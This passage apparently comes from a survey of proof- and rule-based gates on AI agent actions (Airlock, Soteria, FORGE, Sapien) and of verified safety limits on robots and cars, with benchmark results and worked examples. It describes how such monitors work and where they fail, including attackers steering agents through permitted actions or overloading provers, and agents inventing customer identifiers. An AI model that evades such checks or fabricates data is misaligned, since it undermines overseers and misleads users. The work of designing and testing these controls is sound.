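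Checking a proof is usually faster than finding one. Ullrich (2026), in *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline*, reports that Lean can rebuild all 9,000 or so files of Mathlib, its main mathematical library, in nine and a half minutes on a large server. But a verifier can also run out of time. Another checker stopped on 5 of the 175,187 files in the Riemann proof because it reached a limit on computation steps, and it accepted them when the limit was raised. A gate with a tight limit on checking would have rejected those correct proofs.

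### Proofs that outlast a delay

The Airlock doesn't freeze the world while an agent looks for a proof. It keeps running control steps, in which it reads the current state and, if necessary, acts to keep the contract satisfied. After each step, it publishes a numbered view, the part of the state that the agent may see. A request then goes through these stages:

1. The agent picks a view, numbered k₀, and an allowance of n control steps.
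2. It looks for a proof that the call will be safe at any point within those n steps.
3. The Airlock checks the proof while continuing its control steps.
4. If the proof is correct and the current step number is at most k₀ + n, the call runs. Otherwise, the request has expired.

Ciliberto and colleagues call the statement to be proved a delayed obligation. Let Dⁿ(s, s′) mean that state s can develop into state s′ within at most n control steps while the contract is active. Let A(i, s′) mean that a call with input i is possible in s′ and that all its outcomes satisfy the contract. For an agent that sees v, the delayed obligation is:

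∀ s, s′: (View(s) = v ∧ C(s) ∧ Dⁿ(s, s′)) ⇒ A(i, s′)

When n = 0, this is the ordinary obligation described earlier. A larger n adds possible states s′, and the call has to be safe in all of them, so the statement can only become harder to satisfy.

Consider an invented example. An agent has committed 900 EUR of a 2,000 EUR budget. Meanwhile, charges that it doesn't control, such as the bill for computers it has already rented, can add up to 5 EUR per control step. (Assume that these charges pause during a payment, and ignore the cost of shutting the computers down.) After n steps, the total may have reached 900 + 5n, so the agent can prove that a payment of q is safe only if:

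900 + 5n + q ≤ 2,000, which means q ≤ 1,100 − 5n

If a control step takes place every 5 seconds, each second of delay removes 1 EUR from the largest payment that the agent can justify:

| Time allowed | Control steps, n | Largest provable payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,100 EUR |
| 100 seconds | 20 | 1,000 EUR |
| 500 seconds | 100 | 600 EUR |
| 1,100 seconds | 220 | 0 EUR |

An agent that needed 165 seconds, the average for the program proofs above, would have to allow 33 steps and could pay at most 935 EUR. If it needed as long as the slowest Iris lemma, it couldn't justify any payment. The payments it couldn't justify might well have been harmless, because the outside charges may grow more slowly than the model allows.

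The agent also has to choose n before it knows how long the search will take, because n is part of the statement it is trying to prove. If it allows too little time, even a correct proof will arrive too late to use, but if it allows too much, the statement may be false and so have no proof.

The loss depends on how fast the relevant part of the world can change. In the travel contract, the budget clause counts commitments, and only the agent's own bookings add to them. The total doesn't change while the agent thinks, so a large n causes no loss for that clause.

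The agent can also reduce the loss by doing the hard reasoning before it picks a view. It could spend hours proving a lemma that any payment q is safe whenever the committed amount plus q is at most 2,000 EUR. This lemma doesn't depend on the current total, so it doesn't expire. When the agent wants to pay, it only has to add the current numbers, which takes little time and allows a small n.

The Airlock also requires that no other call by the agent has run since the chosen view. Without this rule, an agent with 1,100 EUR left could prove from the same view that each of two 700 EUR payments was safe, and then make both. But the rule also prevents an agent from preparing several calls from one view and then running them in quick succession.

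### When no proof arrives in time

The safest response to a timeout is often to wait, so that the agent can try again from a newer view. But waiting has to be safe too. Take the earlier agent that rents cloud computers, with a bill of b so far, a running cost of at most r per hour and a shutdown time of h hours. If the next control step is p hours away, the Airlock can wait only if:

b + r(p + h) ≤ B

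At 40 EUR an hour, a six-minute wait adds 4 EUR to the 20 EUR the agent already reserves for the shutdown. Once less than 24 EUR is left, the Airlock must act.

If time runs out before the agent finds a proof, it can use a fallback that the contract's designers have already proved safe under the contract, so the agent needs no new proof in an emergency. Here the fallback shuts the computers down but leaves the contract open. The agent loses running jobs, but it can start new ones later if it can justify them. Robots and vehicles use braking as a similar fallback.

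Ending the whole job is simpler but usually worse for the user. If the travel contract ends after the agent has booked two of the three nights, the family gets the 300 EUR fee back but may still have to pay the two hotels. The budget guarantee still holds, because the recorded commitments already cover any charges that arrive late, but the family loses the trip.

The agent could also ask a person. If the person's approval replaces the proof, the action is only as safe as that person's judgment. The contract can instead make the person an appointed judge, as described earlier, and still require proof for everything else. But approval can't establish a missing fact about the budget. Waiting can also use up the time available. In the example with growing charges, if the answer takes 20 minutes, the agent can no longer prove any payment safe.

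The last option is to let the action through without a proof, which preserves the most capability in the short run. But it removes the guarantee for the actions that are hardest to prove safe. An agent under an attacker's influence could choose such actions, or make a harmful one so complex that the prover runs out of time. Running a weaker check after the timeout, like the call-by-call monitor in Soteria, limits the damage, but the action then has only that check's guarantee.

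Rule-check gates also need a default for actions that no rule covers. In FORGE, a "deny" overrides any "allow", and the operator chooses the default that applies when the rules produce neither. A default of "allow" suits rules that list known dangers, while "deny" suits rules that list approved actions. FORGE always finishes its evaluation, so if the rules produce neither result, they have a gap that more time wouldn't fill.

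Some timeouts are unrelated to the difficulty of the proof. Lwin found 229 recorded proof failures that were login errors, in which the prover had never started. A similar outage would cause a gate to block an agent's action. Gates should record why a proof is missing so that the agent can retry after a service failure or choose a different action after a counterexample.

### Needing fewer proofs

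Suppose a task takes 20 tool calls, and each needs a proof as hard as the software proofs above, at 165 seconds and $0.62 apiece. The proofs would take 55 minutes and cost $12.40. If only three calls needed such a proof, the proofs would take about 8 minutes and cost $1.86.

One approach is to gate only consequential actions. FORGE intercepts actions that affect the outside world or are security-sensitive, such as sending an email. It lets other events pass but records them, because a harmless-looking file read may later determine whether an email is safe to send.

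It is hard to decide which actions are harmless. Ciliberto and colleagues note that even a query that changes no data can cost money or reveal something to the service that answers it. A web search for a rare disease, for example, reveals something about the user to the search company. If designers exempt such an action from the proof requirement, no later proof can undo the disclosure. The Airlock requires a proof for every call, but many of these proofs are trivial. In the travel session, the proof for downloading email is one line, essentially that the contract held before and the download changes nothing it covers.

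Verifying a whole plan in advance means searching for the proof before the agent has booked or paid for anything, so a long search delays the task but doesn't leave it half finished. It can also save effort, because one proof can cover many steps. But the proof has to hold for every answer the tools might return. With five calls and three possible kinds of answer to each, there are 243 paths through the plan. A general argument may cover all of them at once, for instance if the plan caps its total spending, but the agent then has to set the cap before it has seen any prices.

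A plan also relies on older information than a single call does. In the budget example, a payment that the plan makes 100 control steps after its view can be at most 600 EUR, even if finding the proof took no time. An agent that proves one call at a time can use a fresh reading for each payment. Plans therefore work best where the world changes slowly or the contract reserves resources in advance.

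Reusing earlier proofs helps with both approaches. While speeding up a tool for JSON data, Ye and colleagues' agents proved lemmas about classifying characters and later reused them for a different function. In *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification*, a language model prepares useful lemmas before the main search, at a mean cost of $0.12 or $0.17 per verification condition, depending on the benchmark. But in 6 of the 25 cases in the paper's failure analysis, the extra lemmas led the model to try a different strategy and give up early.

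Ciliberto and colleagues want to make this kind of reuse routine with capability modules, which package a tool with its model and proved facts about it. Whoever builds a payment module proves once that it records every payment instruction before sending it. Any contract that uses the module under the same conditions can rely on that proof. To make a payment, an agent then only has to show that the new limit fits the budget.

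Combining modules takes care because one tool's effects may continue while another is running. For example, a merchant might process an earlier payment while the agent is booking a hotel. The two modules' proofs remain valid in combination if the payment module's model allows for such late charges. Otherwise, someone has to revise the model or analyse the two tools as one. Each new contract also needs its own clauses and fallback, and an argument that the clauses capture what the parties mean by safety.

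A library of proved facts also needs maintenance. If a payment provider changes who may issue instructions, the old proof about the payment module is still valid, but one of its assumptions may no longer be true. Ciliberto and colleagues propose recording which guarantees depend on which assumptions, so that people can tell which contracts to review after a change. Until that review is done, a cautious operator would have to suspend the affected tools, and every agent that relies on them would lose them at the same time.

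## How much do software agents lose when their actions are gated?

Measured effects of gating software agents range from heavy losses to large gains. On AgentDojo, even FORGE's finer rules cut GPT-4o's task success by 21.2 percentage points. Four other sets of experiments, mostly with newer models, found small losses, no change or improvements. The Airlock requires a proof for every action, but none of these experiments did. Soteria comes closest, because it tries to prove a whole plan safe before the agent starts. The other gates check rules or ask a language model to judge, so their results are better evidence of what agents lose when actions are blocked than of what they would lose from the need to find proofs.

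### Agents that were already failing

Sah and colleagues coined the term "verifier tax" for the extra conversation and computing that a gate causes. They ran 2,970 episodes of τ-bench, using 50 airline tasks, 115 shop tasks and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Without the gate, the model calls tools directly. With it, the same model also acts as a planner and as a verifier whose prompt contains the company's policy rules. The verifier approves each proposed action or returns an objection, and the agent can then revise the action. If the verifier rejects three attempts in one turn, the third runs anyway.

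The results, in per cent except for the last column, were:

| | Success, no gate | Success, gate | Safe success, no gate | Safe success, gate | Tokens, relative to no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.8× |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 2.6× |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 2.2× |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.0× |

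The study's best-known finding is that the gate intercepted up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions, yet safe success stayed below 5 per cent. Safe success was already between 0 and 2.6 per cent without the gate, so the gate did not cause the low rate. Overall success barely changed either. An agent that does nothing would have beaten both models on the airline tasks and GLM-4-9B on the shop tasks.

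Most of the violations were invented or unsupported identifiers, such as the made-up name and postcode described earlier. For GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, the audit found them in 93.7 per cent of episodes. The verifier could not have stopped many of these, because it was prompted to approve every customer lookup. An agent has to look customers up before it can confirm who they are, but this rule also lets through lookups with invented details, so the 94 per cent interception rate probably excludes most of these cases. Sah and colleagues suggest replacing the language model's judgment with a program that rejects any identifier that did not appear earlier in the session.

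The audit may also have been too strict. In one airline run, a customer demanded a refund for a ticket supposedly bought 10 hours earlier. The booking record showed that more than 24 hours had passed, so the verifier rejected the refund, and the agent explained the policy and transferred the customer to a person. Sah and colleagues present this as a safe recovery by GPT-OSS-20B with the gate, but they report no safe successes for that combination on the airline tasks.

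This gate is not strict, because it lets the third attempt through, but that had little effect on the results. Only 28 episodes reached that point, and treating them as failures would have changed the outcome of one. Extra attempts would probably not have helped, since the verifier returned the same objection all three times in those episodes. In a separate test on the shop tasks, raising the conversation limit from 15 to 30 turns increased GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from 3.2 to 5.2 per cent, and raising it further, to as many as 80 turns, added nothing.

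A second gated design, whose verifier had no policy rules, still used 2.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens as the ungated agent. The policy therefore added little, and most of the extra tokens came from having a model plan and check every turn. Token use was especially high in long episodes. On the airline tasks, the 95th percentile for GLM-4-9B was 335,000 tokens with the gate and 129,000 without it.

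### Proving a plan before acting

Soteria replaces the language-model judge with formal rules and gives the agent a plan to return to after a rejection. He et al. built it in four stages.

The first stage happens once for each kind of work. A language model drafts formal rules from the company's policy, and people go through the policy clause by clause to correct the drafts and fill gaps. One airline rule lets the agent cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer has not yet flown any part of it:

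∀ c: Cancel. ∃ c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

Here c and c′ are tool calls, and c′ ≺ c means that c′ came first. Other rules track where data came from, so the agent must base a refund on a reservation it has looked up. Each tool also has a contract that states what must be true before a call and what the call guarantees afterwards.

In the second stage, the model answers a request by writing a plan as a flowchart. Each arrow can carry a tool call and a guard, which is a condition for following that arrow. A plan for a cancellation might look up the reservation, calculate the time since booking, cancel if it is at most 24 hours, and otherwise refuse.

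The third stage is the proof. For each step s of the plan, Soteria computes a formula Σ(s) that covers every situation in which the agent could arrive there. If the agent would call a tool with precondition P under guard g, Dafny has to prove:

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P

To exclude dead ends, it also has to prove that the agent can always follow at least one of the outgoing arrows:

Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

Finally, Dafny has to prove that the calls on every path through the plan obey every rule. The cancellation plan fails this test because it never checks for flights already flown. Soteria returns the error to the model, which can retry up to eight times.

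Proving a whole plan makes it possible to enforce some rules about what must happen later. One such rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate that only blocks actions cannot make the agent do this, but a verified plan includes the step on every path.

In the fourth stage, the agent carries out the task while it can see the remaining steps of the plan. It can deviate from them, for instance to answer an unrelated question from the customer. A monitor compares every call with the rules and the record of earlier calls, without using a theorem prover. If the agent tries to cancel without the required check, the monitor blocks the call and names the missing step. The agent can then run the check and try again.

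The main experiments used Soteria's flexible mode, in which the agent can still act under the monitor if the proof fails. Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only the steps of a fully verified plan.

Reusable sub-plans make the proofs much easier to find. He et al. prepared verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. A larger plan can call one as if it were a single tool, relying on its contract without checking its contents again. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, the planner produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 planning turns with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them. Sub-plans also raised the share that passed on the first attempt from 23.3 to 48.5 per cent.

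### Where Soteria's gains came from

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. There were 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks from τ²-bench, plus 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with many software tools. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, with success in per cent:

| | Success, no gate | Safe success, no gate | Safe success, Soteria | Cost per task, no gate | Cost per task, Soteria |
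|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0 | 52.0 | 88.0 | $0.318 | $0.796 |
| Shop | 53.5 | 46.5 | 90.4 | $0.370 | $0.640 |
| Toolathlon | 30.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 | $0.972 | $0.431 |

Soteria's overall success rate equals its safe success rate, because the monitor blocks every violation that the scoring counts. Soteria also raised the safe success rate of the other three models on all three benchmarks. On the airline and shop tasks, every model completed more tasks with Soteria than without it, even counting the tasks that the ungated agent completed unsafely.

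Conversations cost more with Soteria because the model makes a new plan at every turn. But the agent also completes more tasks, so the cost per safe completion rises less than the cost per conversation on the airline tasks, from $0.61 to $0.90, and falls on the shop tasks, from $0.80 to $0.71. On Toolathlon, the model makes one plan for the whole task, which saves the agent many wasted steps, and the cost per safe completion falls from $8.38 to $2.32.

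Toolathlon is also where Soteria most clearly reduced capability. Without the gate, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks, 5 of them safely. With Soteria, it completed 8, all safely. If an unsafe completion is worth w times as much as a safe one, the loss in safe completions is:

L(w) = (5 − 8) + w(8 − 0) = 8w − 3

Soteria therefore does worse if an unsafe completion is worth more than three-eighths of a safe one. That could easily be true here, because some of the Toolathlon rules concern good working habits. For example, an agent that writes a correct file without reading it back has broken a rule, but the user still gets a correct file. Other rules, such as a ban on deleting data files, protect against real damage. The right value of w depends on which rules the agent broke.

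On the shop tasks, much of the gain seems to come from having a plan. Without Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 made the expected database change in only 57 per cent of the tasks that needed one, and it handed the customer to a person in 23 tasks. In one of those 23, where the customer wanted to exchange an item, the agent found the customer, the order and the product in 11 calls, some of them repeats, and then transferred the conversation. With Soteria, the same model completed the exchange because the plan specified which change to make. A company could give its agent such a plan without gating its actions.

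He and colleagues also added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks. Safe success, in per cent, was:

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No plan or gate | 34 | 28 |
| Plan without verification | 44 | 32 |
| Dafny verification added | 46 | 32 |
| Sub-plans added | 50 | 38 |
| Monitor added (full Soteria) | 60 | 62 |

Verification alone added 2 points for one model and nothing for the other, while raising the cost per task by about a third to a half. The monitor added 10 and 24 points. No run combined the monitor with an unverified plan, so these figures don't show how much of the final result depends on the proofs. Each figure comes from a single run of 50 tasks, so one task is worth 2 points.

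A repeated comparison gives more reason to doubt that the proofs were essential. He and colleagues ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight to save money. Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent safe success, compared with 35.2 per cent without a gate. AgentSpec, a simpler rule monitor without plans or proofs, averaged 48.0 per cent, and its 95 per cent confidence interval overlaps with Soteria's. AgentSpec therefore achieved most of the gain, but it still let through an average of 4.4 violations per run.

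Soteria had no violations in any experiment, which is expected because it was scored with the monitor's own rules. The researchers also corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. A company with a new policy would have no test results to use for such corrections.

### When the agent already does well

FORGE doesn't make plans, so its customer-service results are closer to a test of rule checks alone. Palumbo and colleagues used the same numbers of τ²-bench tasks with three leading models, running each task four times with FORGE and four times without. Both versions of the agent had the full policy in their prompts. The table gives the average success rate and the share of tasks that succeeded in all four runs, both in per cent:

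| | Success, no gate | Success, FORGE | All four runs, no gate | All four runs, FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, airline | 78.5 | 86.0 | 64.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.2, airline | 63.0 | 77.5 | 34.0 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, airline | 82.5 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 68.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, shop | 88.4 | 89.0 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2, shop | 82.9 | 86.0 | 64.0 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shop | 87.5 | 87.3 | 74.6 | 77.2 |

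Rule checks can raise an agent's success rate by blocking changes that would make the final database wrong. For example, one of FORGE's rules stops the agent from booking checked bags that the customer didn't ask for.

FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 airline task-model pairs. Success in those 33 rose by 31.1 points, which accounts for the entire average gain of 6.8 points across all 150. These are raw success rates, so they don't show how many completed tasks broke the policy.

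FORGE added little overhead. The average airline run went from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds, and its cost from 25.7 to 26.6 cents. Soteria's costs rose far more because it calls a model to plan at every turn, while FORGE adds model calls only when it blocks an action.

FORGE's overhead was higher on MALADE, the system described earlier in which five agents determine whether a type of drug is linked to a health problem. The agents reached the right answer in every run with or without FORGE, but in the 15 runs without it, they made 40 searches without the required approval. With FORGE, the average run took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4 and cost 7.1 cents instead of 5.9, because agents typically tried to search, got blocked, asked for approval and tried again. The runs covered only three questions and approval was a formality, so a real restriction could have a larger effect.

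All these tests involve agents with a fixed job. For assistants that accept any request, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, had a language model write a new policy for each request. The model sees only the request and the tool descriptions, so text planted in an email cannot influence it. If the user wants to "refund the person who sent me money last week", the policy lets the agent list recent transactions and then make a payment only if the recipient and amount match a sender and an amount in those transactions. If the user asks the agent to work through a to-do list, the policy leaves a gap, which the model fills once the agent has fetched the list.

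Sapien enforces each policy with a program, although some policies also include yes-or-no questions for a language model. Nobody proves or checks by hand that the policy matches the request. On a random sample of 20 Toolathlon tasks with four models, including Claude Opus 5, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 of 80 without it. The two-run difference could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss of several percentage points. On AgentDojo, each model completed 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien.

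Tiffany and colleagues measured protection by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checking whether the policy left any way to reach the attacker's goal. The policies ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo but only 62 to 85 per cent on the Toolathlon sample. Most of the remaining attacks worked through the content of a permitted action, such as the text of a file, which a program cannot easily check. The small loss of capability therefore came with a weaker guarantee on the longer Toolathlon tasks.

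A simple allowlist generated for each request gave less protection than Sapien, and agents using it completed fewer tasks on Toolathlon. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. The to-do list included sending a reply, but the allowlist excluded sending email because the user's request hadn't mentioned it, so the task failed. Sapien allowed the agent to reply after it had read the to-do list, but only to the person who sent it.

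Sapien mainly makes agents slower. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average time across all 108 Toolathlon tasks rose from 548 to 679 seconds. Writing the policy took 148 seconds, but the policy also guided the agent, which needed about a fifth fewer model calls on tasks it completed both with and without Sapien. Short tasks leave less room for such savings. On AgentDojo, average times rose from 12–62 seconds to 66–144 seconds, depending on the model.

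### Why the results differ

Three of the studies used shop tasks from the same family of benchmarks, which allows a rough comparison of raw success, in per cent:

| | Model | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | 21.2 | 21.5 |
| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5 | 90.4 |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.4 | 89.0 |

The two Claude models score almost the same with a gate, but without one the newer model scores 35 points lower. Something in the test set-ups must explain this gap. He and colleagues ran their models at low reasoning effort, which may be part of the reason, but neither study isolates the cause. Soteria's gain on the shop tasks would be 2 points instead of 37 if it were measured from the higher ungated score, so it depends as much on the ungated agent as on the gate.

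A gate can raise an agent's success rate only if the agent would otherwise make mistakes that the rules catch and can find a permitted way to finish after being blocked. GPT-OSS-20B made many such mistakes but rarely recovered. Of FORGE's three airline agents, GPT-5.2 had the lowest ungated score and gained the most from the gate, 14.5 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest ungated score and lost 1.5 points. Stronger models may therefore gain less from a gate as they learn to follow the policy without it, even though they recover better when blocked.

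Recovery also depends on what information the agent gets after a rejection. Agent-C, described earlier, steers the model to a permitted call. Soteria shows the rest of the plan, and FORGE and Sapien report which condition failed. Dantas and colleagues hypothesize that agents without such help get stuck because a model may rarely have seen rejected actions during training, so a rejection puts it in an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps, and the mistakes are independent, it makes about Tε mistakes. If each mistake leads to further unfamiliar situations, the total can grow in proportion to T²ε, in which case doubling the length of a task would quadruple the number of mistakes. No study in their survey tests this explanation.

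Guidance cannot help if the gate wrongly rejects the only action that would complete the task. Sapien's agents got past 84 per cent of rejections within one retry on the full Toolathlon benchmark. On AgentDojo, they made a permitted call after only 17 of 54 rejections, and 11 of the 20 runs with a rejection failed. Most of the AgentDojo rejections blocked the change the user had requested, such as a new amount for a scheduled payment, so the agent could only repeat the call or give up.

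Many of these failures came from errors in the rules. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Another blocked an update to a "standing order" for rent because the database stored it as a one-time payment. These losses to conservatism came from a faulty specification, so a better prover would not recover them. The customer-service rules had an advantage over Sapien's policies because people could check them before use and each set covered a single company policy.

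### How firm the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues graded the main claims in this field with GRADE, a method for rating how certain a body of evidence is. Every claim starts at High and drops one level for each of these problems in its evidence: weak study design, conflicting results, tests that differ from real use, and too little data. The lowest grade, Very Low, means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

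The verifier tax is graded Very Low. It loses one level for each of three reasons: the study gives no confidence intervals for its headline figures, it covers only simulated customer service, and nobody has replicated it. The more optimistic finding that run-time enforcement can achieve perfect compliance in narrow domains is also graded Very Low, as are five other claims. Only two of the nine claims reach Moderate, and neither concerns how much capability agents lose when their actions are gated.

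Even a low grade is too high for the verifier tax, which the survey words as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate), because the policy-based gate never lowered safe success in Sah and colleagues' results. The survey also suggests that agents invent identities because the gate blocks the legitimate route. But the run that Sah and colleagues use to illustrate an invented identity had no gate, and the agent made up the customer in its first action.

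The survey's main search took place in May 2026, and its grades do not cover the results for Soteria, FORGE or Sapien. By the survey's criteria, Soteria's improvement over an ungated agent would rate Low at best, because it would lose one level for using simulated tasks and another for resting on a single study. FORGE's customer-service results and Sapien's would lose two levels for the same reasons.

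The direction of the customer-service results is more certain than the exact percentages. Four studies (Palumbo and colleagues, He and colleagues, NOMOS, and Agent-C) found that agents can keep most or all of their success under well-made rules, and sometimes improve. But all four used written policies for airlines and shops, where one set of rules covers every request. The evidence is thinner and less consistent for assistants that accept any request. FORGE reported large losses on AgentDojo with an older model, Summers and colleagues reported gains with separate rules for each type of request, and Sapien reported small losses under policies that no person had checked.

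## How much do robots, vehicles and aircraft lose under verified safety limits?

A gate should reduce performance least on machines whose physics engineers already understand. The equations of motion for a drone or a car supply most of the world model, and the specification is often a boundary in space or a speed limit, which is easier to state than a refund policy. Engineers can do the difficult reasoning before the machine starts, so the gate only has to run a short calculation for each command. Many machines also have a good fallback, such as braking. Results in experiments still range from better performance to the loss of most of it, depending largely on how many of the truly safe states the engineers managed to verify.

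Most gates in this section check each command against a model or a set of states that engineers worked out in advance. None of them requires the machine to find a new proof while it runs.

### Computing the safe actions in advance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains how to build a shield for a learning agent. Its running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent controls the inlet valve and tries to save energy. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second can flow out at any time. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

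The shield comes from these steps:

1. A program combines the specification and the model into a game. The agent chooses the valve position, and an imaginary opponent chooses any water flow that the model allows. For the tank, the game has 602 states.
2. The program marks every state that breaks the specification, then every state from which the opponent can force the game into a marked state, and repeats this until no new state qualifies. The unmarked states form a set W, in which the agent can stay safe forever.
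3. While the agent runs, the shield permits an action only if it leads to W.

If g is the current state of the game, l the latest observation and δ(g, l, a) the state that follows action a, then:

permitted actions = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. From 93 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 99, but from 94 the tank could fill before the valve is allowed to close.

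Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if it could make a violation unavoidable in some environment that fits the model. The shield therefore permits every action in the set M defined earlier, so the agent loses nothing to missing proofs or timeouts. The remaining loss comes from the model's conservatism. If the real inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 94 litres would be harmless, but the shield would still forbid it.

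Building the shields took 2 seconds or less in the grid-world, car and water-tank tests. In those tests, the shielded agents generally learned faster than the unshielded ones, partly because an agent could learn from a rejected action and its replacement in the same step. In an Atari submarine game, the shield prevented violations without changing performance. (The exact synthesis of a shield can still become very expensive for large models, as described earlier.)

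Shields lose some of these properties when the specification tolerates a small risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that such a shield cannot always both guarantee safety and be as permissive as possible. Suppose a drone's specification allows at most a 1 per cent chance of a crash per flight, and each of two shortcuts adds 0.6 percentage points. The drone can safely take either shortcut, but not both. A shield that uses only the drone's current position has to ban one of them on every flight. A more permissive shield has to keep a record of what the drone has already done, and the list of permitted combinations of history and action can become very large.

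### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex design avoids listing safe actions. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces it to engineers who wanted to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler verified backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can also return control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable.

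Let S be the set of states from which the backup can keep the machine safe. The rule is then:

command = the main controller's command, if the predicted next state is in S; otherwise, the backup's command

Engineers can compute S in advance, or the monitor can test each state by simulation. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that uses simulation to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. The monitor simulates the proposed command for one step and then the backup for up to 100 steps. If any simulated state crosses the limit, the backup takes over.

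As with a shield, only the backup and the monitor have to be verified, not the main controller. The performance loss depends on the backup, which usually does the task less well than the main controller. A weak backup also makes S small, because the monitor must reject any state from which that backup could not recover, even if a better one could.

### Making the smallest correction

A control barrier function allows the gate to adjust a command without handing over control. Engineers choose a function h(s) that is at least zero in every state they consider safe and that falls towards zero as the machine approaches danger. The gate then solves:

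minimise ‖u − u_wanted‖, subject to h(next state) ≥ α · h(current state)

Here u_wanted is the controller's command and u is the command the gate sends on. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, determines how early the gate intervenes (*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, 2025).

In an invented example, a slow robot that can stop at once is h metres from a wall. It starts at h = 10, is set to move 3 metres per step, and has to get within 1 metre of the wall. Without a gate, this takes 3 steps. With α = 0.5, the robot may cover at most half the remaining distance in each step, and it needs 4 steps. With α = 0.9, it may cover at most a tenth, and it needs 22. The robot avoids the wall at both settings, so the extra 18 steps come entirely from cautious tuning.

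A badly chosen h can also leave the gate without any permitted command. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) compares how long four controllers take to reach a goal. One that used an ordinary barrier function had 8 violations because its constraints had no solution. The paper's method, FlowBarrier, had no violations, needed the least computation, and reached the goal in a competitive time.

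### A braking example

The numbers in the world model can matter more than the choice of mechanism. Consider an invented car that may drive only as fast as it can stop within the clear road ahead. With speed v, reaction time ρ and guaranteed braking b, it needs this distance:

d = vρ + v²/(2b)

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds covers 10 metres before it starts to brake. If the engineers can guarantee 8 m/s² of braking, it then needs 25 metres to stop, for a total of 35. If they can guarantee only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road might be wet, the braking distance doubles to 50 metres, for a total of 60.

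| | Guaranteed braking of 8 m/s² | Guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance needed at 20 m/s | 35 m | 60 m |
| Highest permitted speed with 35 m of clear road | 20 m/s | 14.9 m/s |
| Cars per lane per hour at 20 m/s | 1,800 | 1,108 |

(The last row assumes 5-metre cars that each keep their full stopping distance from the car in front.)

On a dry road, where the brakes can slow the car at 8 m/s², the cautious model reduces either the car's speed by about a quarter or the lane's capacity by 38 per cent. This loss occurs on every trip, including the vast majority on which nothing goes wrong.

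Keeping the full stopping distance amounts to assuming that the car in front could stop dead. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from the company Mobileye, assumes only that it brakes no harder than some limit. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, define the gap as safe if the rear car can accelerate at up to a during its reaction time, then brake at b_r, and still not hit a front car that brakes at up to b_f. With speeds v_r and v_f, the required gap is:

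v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

If both cars drive at 20 m/s, the rear car doesn't accelerate and both cars are assumed to brake at 8 m/s², the required gap shrinks from 35 metres to 10. If the front car might brake at 16 m/s², like a racing car, the required gap is 22.5 metres. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) acknowledges that planning for the strongest brakes on any vehicle in the world would be safe but "not be very useful", and would worsen traffic flow. Somebody therefore has to choose what counts as reasonable braking, and that choice largely determines how much the rule reduces road capacity.

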